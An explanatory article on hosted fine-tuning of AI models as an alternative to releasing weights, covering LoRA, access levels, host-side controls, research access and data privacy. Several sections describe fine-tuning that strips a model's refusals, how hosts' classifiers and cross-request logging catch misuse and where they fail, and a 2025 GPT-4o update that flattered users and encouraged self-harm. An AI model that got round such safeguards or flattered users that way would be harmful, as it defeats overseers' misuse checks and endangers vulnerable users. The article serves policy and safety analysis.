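# Hosted fine-tuning of frontier AI models as an alternative to releasing their weights

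## What is hosted fine-tuning, and how could it limit misuse?

Hosted fine-tuning lets people adapt an AI model without getting a copy of it. A customer sends training examples to the company that runs the model. The company trains the model further on those examples, on its own servers, and the customer then uses the result over the internet. The main alternative is to publish the model so that anyone can download it and adapt it on their own machines. Both approaches let a hospital, a law firm or a university laboratory adapt a general model to its own work. Most of the debate about misuse is about who holds the model afterwards, the company alone or anyone who downloads it.

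A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts. But anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model with fairly ordinary code and enough hardware. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, usually under a licence.

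A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still sell access to the model. It puts the model on servers and offers an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends a request, usually a written prompt, and receives an answer. The company that runs the servers is the host. The host is often the developer, but not always. For example, Microsoft's reference page for programmers, *Create a fine-tuning job*, lists models made by OpenAI.

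### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller dataset to change how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example inputs paired with the desired answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, recommends the method for sorting text into categories, nuanced translation, producing output in a fixed format and correcting failures to follow instructions. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from supplied ones. A grader (a program, another model or a person) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one, such as writing code that must pass a test.

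Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so each customer needs a new model as big as the original. This had become an obstacle by 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that take up 350 gigabytes. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed a more efficient method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the change in a small set of extra weights called an adapter.

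The arithmetic is easy to follow for one piece of a model. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Take a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, or about 16.8 million, and full fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Each has 32,768 numbers. Together that makes 65,536, or 0.4% of the original. For an input x the base model computes Wx; the tuned model computes

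Wx + BAx

A constant scales the second term. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two results can be added. B starts as all zeros, so the tuned model is identical to the base model until training changes it. These sizes are typical. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same width and rank, 8, to introduce the method, and gives the general rule that the adapter's size is the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output dimensions.

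The file is this small because BA can only express changes built from eight independent patterns, a limit that full fine-tuning doesn't have. Hu and colleagues guessed that most tasks need no more than that, and tested this on GPT-3 and three smaller language models. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, or better. The file that a fine-tuning run produces shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes when they used rank 4 and put adapters on only some of GPT-3's matrices.

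This is why one host can serve many customers' versions of a single base model. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred full copies of GPT-3 would take up 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred adapters needs about 354 gigabytes. The host loads the base model into its processors' memory once and swaps adapters as requests come in. If the host folds an adapter into W, the model answers as fast as the base model, but the machine cannot easily process several customers' requests in one batch. Keeping the adapter separate makes such batches possible but slows the answers somewhat.

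Outsiders do not always know which method a host uses. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) noted in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that OpenAI did not disclose whether its service trained all of a model's weights or only a small set. If a host does use adapters, keeping them separate from the base model also helps it keep control. It can delete one customer's adapter without affecting anyone else's. Since an adapter does nothing without the base model it fits, even a customer who obtained the 35-megabyte adapter would not have the model.

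### One job, from uploaded data to tuned model

Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts policyholders' letters into forty categories and writes a two-line summary of each letter in the house style. The insurer starts with a few thousand old letters, each paired with the category and summary its staff would give it. The host has the base model's weights.

The insurer uploads the letters as a file with one example per line. The host stores the file and sends back an identifier. The format of the examples varies with the tuning method, as Microsoft explains, but the upload is always required, so the host has a copy of the training data and can inspect it before training starts.

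Next, the insurer's software sends the host a short instruction that names a base model and the uploaded file. In OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, this takes a single command. The insurer may also name a second file of examples, which the host uses only to measure progress during training. The host returns a record of the job and its status. The training runs on the host's machines, where the new weights are created.

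When the job ends, the insurer receives a name for the tuned model, which is the base model combined with this customer's fine-tuning. In OpenAI's example, the name combines the names of the base model and the customer's organisation with a label the customer chose and a short code. The insurer includes this name in its requests and sends each letter to the host, which runs the tuned model on it and returns the category and summary. The insurer has its own data, the answers and a name that works only as long as the host allows. The host has the base model, the adapter or altered weights, and a copy of the training data unless it has deleted it, and it can see every letter the insurer sends.

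The insurer cannot take its tuned model elsewhere, so it depends on the provider to keep the model available. The current version of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* carries a notice that the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform. New users can no longer join, existing users can start jobs only for the coming months, and tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on.

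### Between closed and open

Hosted fine-tuning falls near the middle of the range between fully closed and fully open AI systems. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an app or website, API access, downloadable, and fully open. It treats fine-tuning as an optional part of API access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes it a separate level, which seems the better choice because training lets a customer change a model in ways that prompting does not. The table draws on both schemes but omits staged release, which is more a schedule for widening access than a level of access.

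| Level | What an outsider can do | What leaves the developer's or host's servers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Prompts only, by app or API | Send prompts, read answers | Answers | Midjourney v7, Claude 4 |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train the model on chosen examples | Answers | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study and change the model anywhere | The weights | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
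| Full open source | Also inspect and repeat the training | Weights, training data and code | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

People often use "open source" for the fourth row as well as the fifth. Most models called open source are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training data and code. Some developers also attach licences that restrict use.

A developer cannot undo a move from the third row to the fourth, where the weights are released, because it has no way to collect the copies. It can, however, move a model from prompts only to hosted fine-tuning and back in an afternoon. Developers have sometimes released weights in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, each larger than the last, and watched for abuse in between. Weights have also sometimes become public before the developer intended. Stability AI, which makes image generators, began in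 2022 by offering Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days later.

A model further along the range is not necessarily easier to use. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's large open-weight models, on one's own hardware would require at least $200,000 worth of processors, even with the model's numbers rounded to save memory. Hosted fine-tuning requires neither the hardware nor the skill to run it. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.80 per 100,000 tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one) to tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. This convenience helps the insurer, but it also helps people with worse intentions, and anyone arguing for hosting has to address that.

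### Where the idea came from

When OpenAI released GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in 2020, it offered the model through an API and did not publish the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for research. The models were so large that few organisations could have run them. And the company could respond more easily to misuse, since it could widen access over time, whereas with a published model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". OpenAI listed the commercial reason first, which is relevant whenever a host argues that hosting is the safe choice. At first, OpenAI admitted only approved customers, reviewed each application before it could go live, and cut off uses such as spam and harassment. The announcement also mentioned that customers could already train the model on their own examples.

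Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, turned this practice into a general idea in *Structured Access* (2022), arguing that the debate over which AI research to publish had missed an option. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the model in a controlled way, allowing some uses and blocking others.

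Withholding part of the information does not achieve the same thing, as an example from Shevlane shows. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce any text. Some users gave up, while others found a substitute for the code online and could then use the model without restriction. No amount of disclosure would have limited people to harmless uses.

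Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They include the refusals the developer trains into the model, as well as rules, vetting and limits on the number of requests. Modification controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by altering or rebuilding the model. Neither kind works well alone, because a user who can retrain a model freely can train the refusals out of it. Fine-tuning is difficult for structured access because customers want it, but it is a form of modification. Shevlane proposed letting customers modify the model indirectly, with the developer vetting each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds. Hosts later built roughly this arrangement. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's shorter piece on the same idea, reported that GPT-3's users were fine-tuning it on their own data.

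One objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies a great deal of power. Shevlane accepted the worry and gave two replies. The first was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access, as they do for shops that sell alcohol, and a neutral organisation could host many developers' models under common standards, as a "GitHub for structured access". The second was that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say over what anyone else does, so publication can make democracy harder if democracy means deciding together how to use a technology. This second reply partly answers the claim that open release automatically spreads power. It is less convincing as an answer to a researcher or small company that a host has turned away, and that would have been content with that freedom alone.

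In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for download, and other groups published large models of their own. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) examined what open release achieves and whether other arrangements could achieve it too. They granted that open-sourcing had done far more good than harm in software and, until then, in AI. They also thought that the models of 2023 were probably not yet capable of extreme harm, such as substantially helping with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. But they argued that the risks of publishing some models expected soon could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should then not publish those models, at least at first.

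Seger and colleagues based part of their reasoning on a contrast with ordinary software. When somebody finds a flaw in an open-source program, a fix is usually quick to write and removes the flaw completely, and users want it because the flaw endangers them. A safety fix to an AI model often removes an ability, so people who want that ability have good reason to stay on the old version. The researchers therefore tentatively concluded that openness helps defenders less with AI than with software.

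They grouped the benefits of open release as outside scrutiny, faster progress, and wider control over the technology, and listed substitutes for each. Developers could release models in stages, let vetted researchers download the weights, pay outsiders to find faults, or give trusted researchers deeper access through special APIs. They also listed fine-tuning through an API as a way to get some of the benefits of having the weights, but warned that a host may restrict it for safety or commercial reasons.

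These works still frame the discussion. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) starts from Solaiman, Shevlane, and Seger and colleagues, and objects that all three leave the decision about access to the developer. That is right about what companies do but less fair to the earlier proposals, since Shevlane wanted outside bodies to set the terms and Seger and colleagues called for government oversight.

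### What a host can do that a publisher cannot

The case for hosting rests on a few powers that a host keeps and that a developer permanently gives up when it publishes the weights. These powers apply at successive stages of a fine-tuning job like the insurer's.

Before training starts, the host can ask customers who they are and what they want the model for. It can refuse them, or offer less to those it knows less about. It can also inspect the training data. Seger and colleagues call this the main difference between fine-tuning through an API and fine-tuning downloaded weights, where only the user sees the training examples. Those examples may be meant to restore abilities that the developer deliberately suppressed.

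Once the tuned model is in use, the host can filter its inputs and outputs, usually with a classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or not. A developer can also release a filter with published weights, but users decide whether to run it. They could remove Stable Diffusion's filter by deleting a single line of code. The host can also keep records and use them to spot patterns that no single request would reveal. In a submission to the US government's consultation on open weights, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that if those weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with the company. OpenAI is right that hosting makes misuse more visible, but it is an interested party, and its example involves ordinary prompting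 rather than fine-tuning and doesn't show what the hackers did next.

When something goes wrong with a hosted model, the host can fix it for every user at once or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for users of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, and model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face could remove it. That would hinder casual users, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using and sharing it.

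A developer that publishes a model's weights can still reduce the risk of misuse. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning, and release in stages. But it has to do all of this before publication, when it knows least about what people will do with the model. A licence still formally binds users afterwards, but the developer will rarely catch a breach because it cannot see how people use the model, and a person planning a serious crime will not worry about breaching a licence.

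The same powers also burden honest customers, who must show the host their data and accept its judgement and its changes to the model. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a hosted model can change without notice, while a local copy stays as it was.

### Why cheaper fine-tuning could raise the danger

The comparison so far covers two ways of releasing a model at one point in time. Chan and colleagues added that fine-tuning a downloaded model keeps getting cheaper. They defined risk as the product of hazard (how severe and how common the sources of harm are), exposure and vulnerability, but examined only hazard.

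They saw costs falling in two ways. First, better methods reduce the total cost. LoRA reduced the number of weights to train in GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000, and later work combined it with quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, to cut the memory that fine-tuning needs by a factor of 15. Second, people can share the cost. Volunteers can train one model across many scattered computers, or tune copies separately and merge them. For example, one group can tune a copy on a language and another can tune a copy on a task, and merging the two can produce a model that does the task in that language.

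Chan and colleagues argued that cheaper fine-tuning would make chemical attacks easier for small groups that already want to carry them out, since a suitably tuned model could coach them past obstacles that would otherwise stop them. What these groups hope to gain would stay the same, so more of them would find an attack worth attempting. In principle, cheaper fine-tuning could also help states deter attackers, and the danger would fall if it helped states more. Chan and colleagues thought this unlikely. To deter attackers, a state has to identify and punish them, and it usually struggles because it lacks sensors in the right places or because the attackers are across a border. A better language model solves neither problem. Sharing the cost of fine-tuning raises a different problem, because it leads to more capable models that need testing. The tests are slow and expensive, and some of the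 people building the models may be anonymous.

This argument is based on reasoning about incentives, not measurements, and Chan and colleagues acknowledged its weaknesses. Removing a model's refusals seemed extremely cheap to them, but adding a dangerous ability that the model lacked seemed much less certain to work, because the right training data may be hard to find and some of the know-how is not written down. They also thought that the models of 2023 were not yet much use for such attacks. That reservation is weaker now because, according to Casper and colleagues, developers of closed models report that their systems are approaching critical risk thresholds.

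Chan and colleagues considered the objection that the effort may be futile, since better algorithms will eventually bring any given ability within everyone's reach. They replied that if GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and the cost halves every nine months, it would take about twelve years to fall to $1,000, and society could use those years to prepare. This estimate is fragile. The halving time comes from research on image recognition. A determined group might also have far more than $1,000, and at the same rate the cost falls to $1 million in about five years. Most importantly, the estimate assumes that the group has to train the model itself, which it would not need to do if another developer published a comparable one in the meantime.

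Hosted fine-tuning is getting cheaper, as are other kinds of fine-tuning, and Chan and colleagues observed that it is easier for beginners because the host supplies the computers and the code. Unlike releasing the weights, though, it allows the host to refuse requests.

### Two premises

Whether that is enough depends on two things, and the argument for hosting fails if either is false.

One premise is that the controls work. The host must recognise harmful training data and harmful requests reliably enough to limit misuse, without turning away so many legitimate customers that they leave for models with no controls. Researchers have already shown that fine-tuning through an API can undo a model's safeguards, so the controls may fail. The host must also keep the weights secure. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had individually approved, and they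 leaked within about a week. Those weights were distributed for download, but a hosted model's weights could also be stolen, and a theft would remove all of the host's controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

The other premise is that a person whom the host turns away cannot get equal capability elsewhere. Seger and colleagues use the term "counterfactual possession", borrowed from earlier work by Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, for the likelihood that an attacker would have obtained something anyway. For AI models in general, the premise is doubtful, since the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

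Suppose the host's controls stop a share c of would-be misusers, and a share s of those people then find an equally good model with no controls. Hosting then prevents misuse by a share c × (1 − s) of all would-be misusers. With invented figures, if the controls stop 90% and four in five of those people go elsewhere, hosting prevents misuse by 18%. Improving the controls to stop 99% would raise that only to 19.8%. If just half of the people turned away found a substitute, the original controls would prevent misuse by 45%.

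## What could customers do with it, and what would they lose without the weights?

People want open weights for several reasons. A host can meet some of these needs almost fully and others not at all, which determines how much the public loses when a developer keeps its weights private. It also determines who will accept a host's rules, since a customer who needs something no host can supply will use a downloadable model however good the hosted one is.

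| Reason for wanting the weights | Can a host meet it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting to a trade or language | Mostly | Adding a lot of new knowledge takes more than an ordinary fine-tuning job |
| Lower running cost | Usually | A small model on one's own machine can be cheaper still |
| Commercial products | Yes | The host sets the terms and can change them |
| Safety research | Partly | Developers rarely let outsiders study a closed model's internals |
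| Privacy | Partly | The host has to see data in order to check it |
| Offline use | No | The model runs only on the host's servers |
| Permanence | No | The tuned model ends with its base model |
| Independence from a supplier | Only if the base model is public | Nobody can run an adapter without its base model |

### Adapting a model to a trade or a language

The best-known commercial case is Indeed, a job-search site that sends people recommendations and explains why each job might suit them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the explanations, which let it shorten its prompts by 80%. Indeed went from sending fewer than one million messages a month to roughly 20 million. This is the vendor's account, and it gives no figure for the quality of the explanations before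 and after fine-tuning.

OpenAI gave a clearer baseline for SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that wanted a customer-service model with a good command of telecoms and Korean. Compared with untuned GPT-4, the tuned model summarised conversations 35% better and recognised what callers wanted 33% more accurately, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. OpenAI's staff worked with the company for several weeks to get these results, using techniques that the self-service API did not offer.

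Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, needed even more help because prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning had not given the model enough knowledge of case law. OpenAI then changed every step of the training process and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. Lawyers preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. So a host can adapt a model extensively, but in these cases it did so jointly with a customer it had chosen. Someone who has the weights, the data and the computers can do the same without the host's permission.

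Vendors choose which customers to write about, and their more recent success stories mostly concern reinforcement fine-tuning. In 2025, VentureBeat relayed two from OpenAI's early customers: Accordance AI improved its accuracy on tax analysis by 39%, and Ambience Healthcare's model assigned medical codes 12 points better than physicians. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) advertised an average accuracy gain of 66% over base models. If that is a relative gain, it could mean going from 30% to 50% or from 50% to 83%, and many businesses could use the second model but not the first.

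Jesson's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* reports more mixed results from OpenAI's service on three tasks. In agentic coding, where the model programs in several steps, reinforcement fine-tuning helped and supervised fine-tuning failed. In extracting data from text, reinforcement fine-tuning helped when examples were scarce, but supervised fine-tuning on a larger set did better for much less money. In customer service, reinforcement fine-tuning made the model worse. It also cost 100 to 700 times as much as supervised fine-tuning on the same amount of data. Jesson's employer, TensorZero, makes software for running such jobs, so it had no obvious reason to discourage customers from using them.

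Part of the explanation is that the method reinforces answers the model already gets right, so it can't help a model that never succeeds. If a model gets a task right 1% of the time and writes 16 answers, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If its success rate is zero, that chance stays at zero however long the customer trains it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists some initial success as a condition for using the method, along with a task that is hard to guess. With four options, a quarter of blind guesses earn the reward, and training then strengthens whatever poor reasoning came before them. The insurer's forty categories of letter would be much safer, since only one blind guess in forty would be right.

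### When a prompt or a search would do

Many customers don't need to train a model. A clear prompt may be enough. If the model lacks facts, customers can use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Retrieval works with any hosted model, and customers can correct a document without retraining.

*Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) compares fine-tuning with retrieval on seven personalization tasks, such as tagging films the way a particular user would. A fine-tuned adapter without retrieval beat the base model with retrieval on six of the seven, by 3 to 19 points, with prompts two to five times shorter. The seventh task was to guess which of two references a researcher had cited, using only the researcher's earlier papers as a clue. The adapter scored 0.536 and retrieval 0.549, where chance is 0.5.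 Using both raised the score to 0.716, and also gave the best results on the other six tasks. This makes sense if training teaches the model how to do the task while retrieval supplies the facts about the person.

A model tuned for a narrow task can also beat a larger prompted one. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) studies when a system should ask a user to clarify a question, and which options it should offer. With retrieved documents to work from, small Granite models with adapters scored higher than GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, which tended to offer only some of the valid options. One of the tuned models kept its lead in banking and telecoms, two fields outside its training data. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current frontier model might close the gap with a prompt alone.

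*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) gives some reason to expect that. It tests models that choose among listed options, including on one job much like the insurer's, sorting bank customers' queries into many categories. Fine-tuning raised a tiny model with 0.6 billion weights from 22.2% to 60.5% on that job, partly by teaching it to answer in the right format. A model with 4 billion weights already did well without fine-tuning, and with it improved mostly on the business tasks it was trained on. The study also found that fine-tuning could not add knowledge of the world that the base model lacked.

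Results on medical exam questions seem to show the opposite. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a 4-billion-weight model fine-tuned on medicine clearly beat a general model that could look things up in textbook-style material. Looking things up did not significantly help either model. The two findings may differ because "fine-tuning" covers anything from training on a few thousand examples to extensive further training, and Harvey's 10 billion tokens were closer to the latter. Both findings come from small models that anyone can download. The evidence that fine-tuning helps is strongest for such models, and weaker for the large closed models that only a host can offer.

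### Running cost and commercial products

Fine-tuning lowers running costs mainly by shortening prompts or by letting a smaller model do the work. Indeed cut its prompts to a fifth of their length, so 20 million messages used as many prompt tokens as 4 million had before. Its total use of prompt tokens still grew at least fourfold, because it sent at least twenty times as many messages.

Buying the hardware to run a large model rarely costs less than paying for a hosted one. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors needed to run DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model, cost at least $256,000 in early 2025. DeepSeek's own API charged $1.10 per million output tokens, so the same money would have bought about 233 billion tokens. If Indeed's 20 million monthly messages averaged 100 tokens each, the company would take almost ten years to use that many. This comparison leaves out the API's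 charge for reading prompts, which would favour buying hardware, and the cost of electricity and staff, which would favour the API. The result is very different for small models, some of which run on a personal computer. The financial case for having the weights is therefore strongest for models that are cheap to run, and these are seldom the ones whose release causes the most concern.

Customers can build products on hosted models, as Indeed and Harvey have done. But those products depend on the host's terms, which can treat a company that resells access differently from one that uses the model internally. For instance, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of its most capable models and the rules for them, lets eligible customers temporarily use some of those models without Anthropic storing their data, but only for their own internal applications. A company that wants to offer the same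 option to its customers needs separate terms with Anthropic.

### Safety research

Outside researchers may lose more than businesses do. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) divide the access researchers need into five kinds. The first is sampling, which means sending prompts and reading the answers, ideally with the probability the model gave to each possible next token. The second is fine-tuning, the third is inspecting the model's internals, and the fourth is modifying those internals while the model runs. The fifth, "meta" access, covers background such as the training data, snapshots from earlier in training, and families of related models that differ only in size or tuning.

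They then classified 66 safety papers, which they collected in April 2023, starting from the publications of five AI organisations and adding papers that cited them. In 32 papers, researchers studied a model that they or their organisation had built. Another 22 papers used open models, 6 used an API, and 6 combined these. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models do what users want) or the 25 on interpretability (working out how models function inside) relied on an API alone, but five of the 15 on evaluating models did. The sample is more than three years old and the search method favours company researchers, but the 18 academic papers support the same conclusion, since ten used open models and only one had internal access.

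Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all mainly academics, said access often decided whether a project went ahead. One wanted to study how models respond to fine-tuning but had no practical way to do it, because the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to tune. Others complained that they did not know what they were studying. One author had published an explanation attributing a model's odd behaviour to a particular training method, then learned that the method had never been used on that model.

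The access researchers need depends on their field. Evaluators can do much of their work with prompts and answers, though fine-tuning helps them find abilities that a model does not otherwise show. Alignment researchers need every sort of fine-tuning, including with a custom loss (the number that training tries to reduce, so changing it changes what the model learns). Robustness researchers, who study how models cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs, need both fine-tuning and gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Interpretability researchers need the most access because they read and alter weights and activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it processes a prompt. One interviewee said that "at least at our current level of understanding, you'd need everything".

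Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build a research API with stable versions, token probabilities, model families, fuller documentation, and at least supervised fine-tuning. Trusted researchers would get more flexible tuning. They left out access to the model's internals, which they thought too sensitive while the methods for using them were immature.

Hosts can now supply more than that proposal asked for. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how customers of Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, can use a loss that the host never sees. Write θ for the weights, L for the loss, and ℓᵢ for the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the i-th token. By the chain rule,

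∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂ℓᵢ) × (∂ℓᵢ/∂θ)

The host runs the model and sends the values ℓᵢ to the customer. The customer's computer uses the loss function to work out the first factor and returns the results to the host, which uses the weights to work out the rest. Neither the loss function nor the weights have to be shared. The extra pass through the model raises the computation by half and can triple the time. The method works for any loss that depends on token probabilities, including those for learning from human preferences. It does not work for a loss that depends on activations, because the customer never receives them.

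A host can also supply activations and gradients remotely. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming library and a shared research service that work together. The researcher writes an experiment in ordinary code, and the library turns it into a list of operations and sends it to the server. The server inserts those operations into the model's computation and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In the paper's example, a few lines of code increase the activations of three neurons in a Llama model, so that it produces "lie" instead of "truth". Several researchers can share one loaded copy of the model.

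This kind of service helps even when the weights are public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test, although much better ones were free to download. They blamed this partly on the engineering, since just loading a model with 530 billion weights takes a terabyte of processor memory. Hosted access to a model's internals could be more useful to a university laboratory than weights it cannot run.

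But their service runs open-weight models, so it has no secret weights to protect. Closed developers do, and Bucknall and Trager warned that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately reconstruct the weights without much difficulty. Showing researchers more of a model's internals therefore makes withholding the weights less effective. A host might reduce this risk by returning only summaries, such as which part of a model handles a fact, and leaving out the underlying numbers. The interviewees disagreed about whether this could work, and one thought it would still reveal much of the model's design.

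*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to model internals as highly limited and their access overall as dependent on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists unfiltered fine-tuning among the kinds of access evaluators might receive, because tuning a model on custom data can bring out harmful behaviour and so gives a better idea of the worst it could do. To test whether fine-tuning makes a model dangerous, an evaluator has to submit data that the host's filters are designed to reject, which requires an exemption from the ordinary service that only the developer can grant.

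### Privacy against inspection

A host's main advantage over a publisher is that it can see what customers do, but many customers object to this. The insurer's letters contain medical histories and bank details. A bank may have to follow rules about who can read certain files, even to check them for misuse. Running a model on one's own machines avoids the problem, and some organisations see no alternative. Chan, Kalmath and colleagues at Scale AI worked with a company that could not send information about its financial database to outside APIs, which ruled out a hosted service. They tuned a model that the company could host itself, raising its accuracy at querying the database from 18.8% to 40.6%. A much larger open model reached 21.9% without tuning. These figures come from a vendor.

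Hosts offer several protections against different kinds of exposure. One is a limit on how long they keep data. By default, OpenAI stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but customers it approves can choose zero data retention, under which it stores neither. That option does not cover fine-tuning jobs or uploaded files, which OpenAI keeps until the customer deletes them. If approved, the insurer could prevent OpenAI from storing the letters sorted each day, but OpenAI would still keep the letters used for training until the insurer deleted them.

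Under zero retention, the host can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. A security team might ask either question, and only the combination looks like an attack. For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, a decision it expected to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that the policy could hurt its business, which makes the safety motive easier to believe.

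Both companies have since looked for a way to keep the history without reading it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which the customer stores the data, or OpenAI stores it encrypted under the customer's key. Automated systems look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of the problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system in which the logs can stay in the customer's cloud account and warnings go straight to the customer's own reviewers. This works well against a thief using a bank's stolen password, because the bank wants to catch him. It is a weaker check when the customer is misusing the model, because the person best placed to investigate a warning may have strong reasons to ignore it, though Anthropic's filters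 still examine each request in real time.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw its promise of zero retention from a customer, after written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers have flagged.

Customer-held encryption keys protect stored data from someone who steals a disk and let the customer cut off access later, but the host has to decrypt the data to train on it. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*, withdrawing a key stops new fine-tuning jobs and new deployments of tuned models, but models already deployed keep answering requests until someone deletes those deployments. The host can still run checks during training and use, though the key can prevent it from going back to old files when it later learns what to look for.

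When Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, it does not share customers' training data or prompts with OpenAI, so OpenAI relies on Microsoft to notice misuse. Authorised Microsoft employees can read prompts and answers that the company's systems have flagged. If a customer is approved for modified monitoring, Microsoft does not store this material or have people review it, although automated checks may continue.

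Confidential computing goes furthest in protecting customers' data. It uses processors with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The processor gives the customer cryptographic evidence of which software is running inside, a process called remote attestation, so the customer can check a privacy promise before sending any data. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents a working prototype on commercially available Intel and Nvidia hardware. The prototype protects requests to a model, but fine-tuning would need the same protection during training.

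A host could still run a classifier inside the protected area, and attestation would let both sides confirm which classifier it was. But the host would lose human judgement about the content, because its staff could not look at a borderline case, reconstruct an incident or see what a classifier had missed unless the customer agreed to show them. For fine-tuning, missed cases are the most worrying of these problems, because one bad training file can affect every answer the tuned model later gives. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can improve both safety and privacy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

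### Offline use, permanence and independence

Customers who can't reliably connect to a host, such as crews at sea, clinics with poor internet and agencies on secure government networks, need a local copy of the model. They no longer need a data centre to fine-tune it either, since *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* shows that a phone can fine-tune a model with 3 billion weights. A model that size is far below the frontier, but it may be enough for a translation aid or a form-filling tool.

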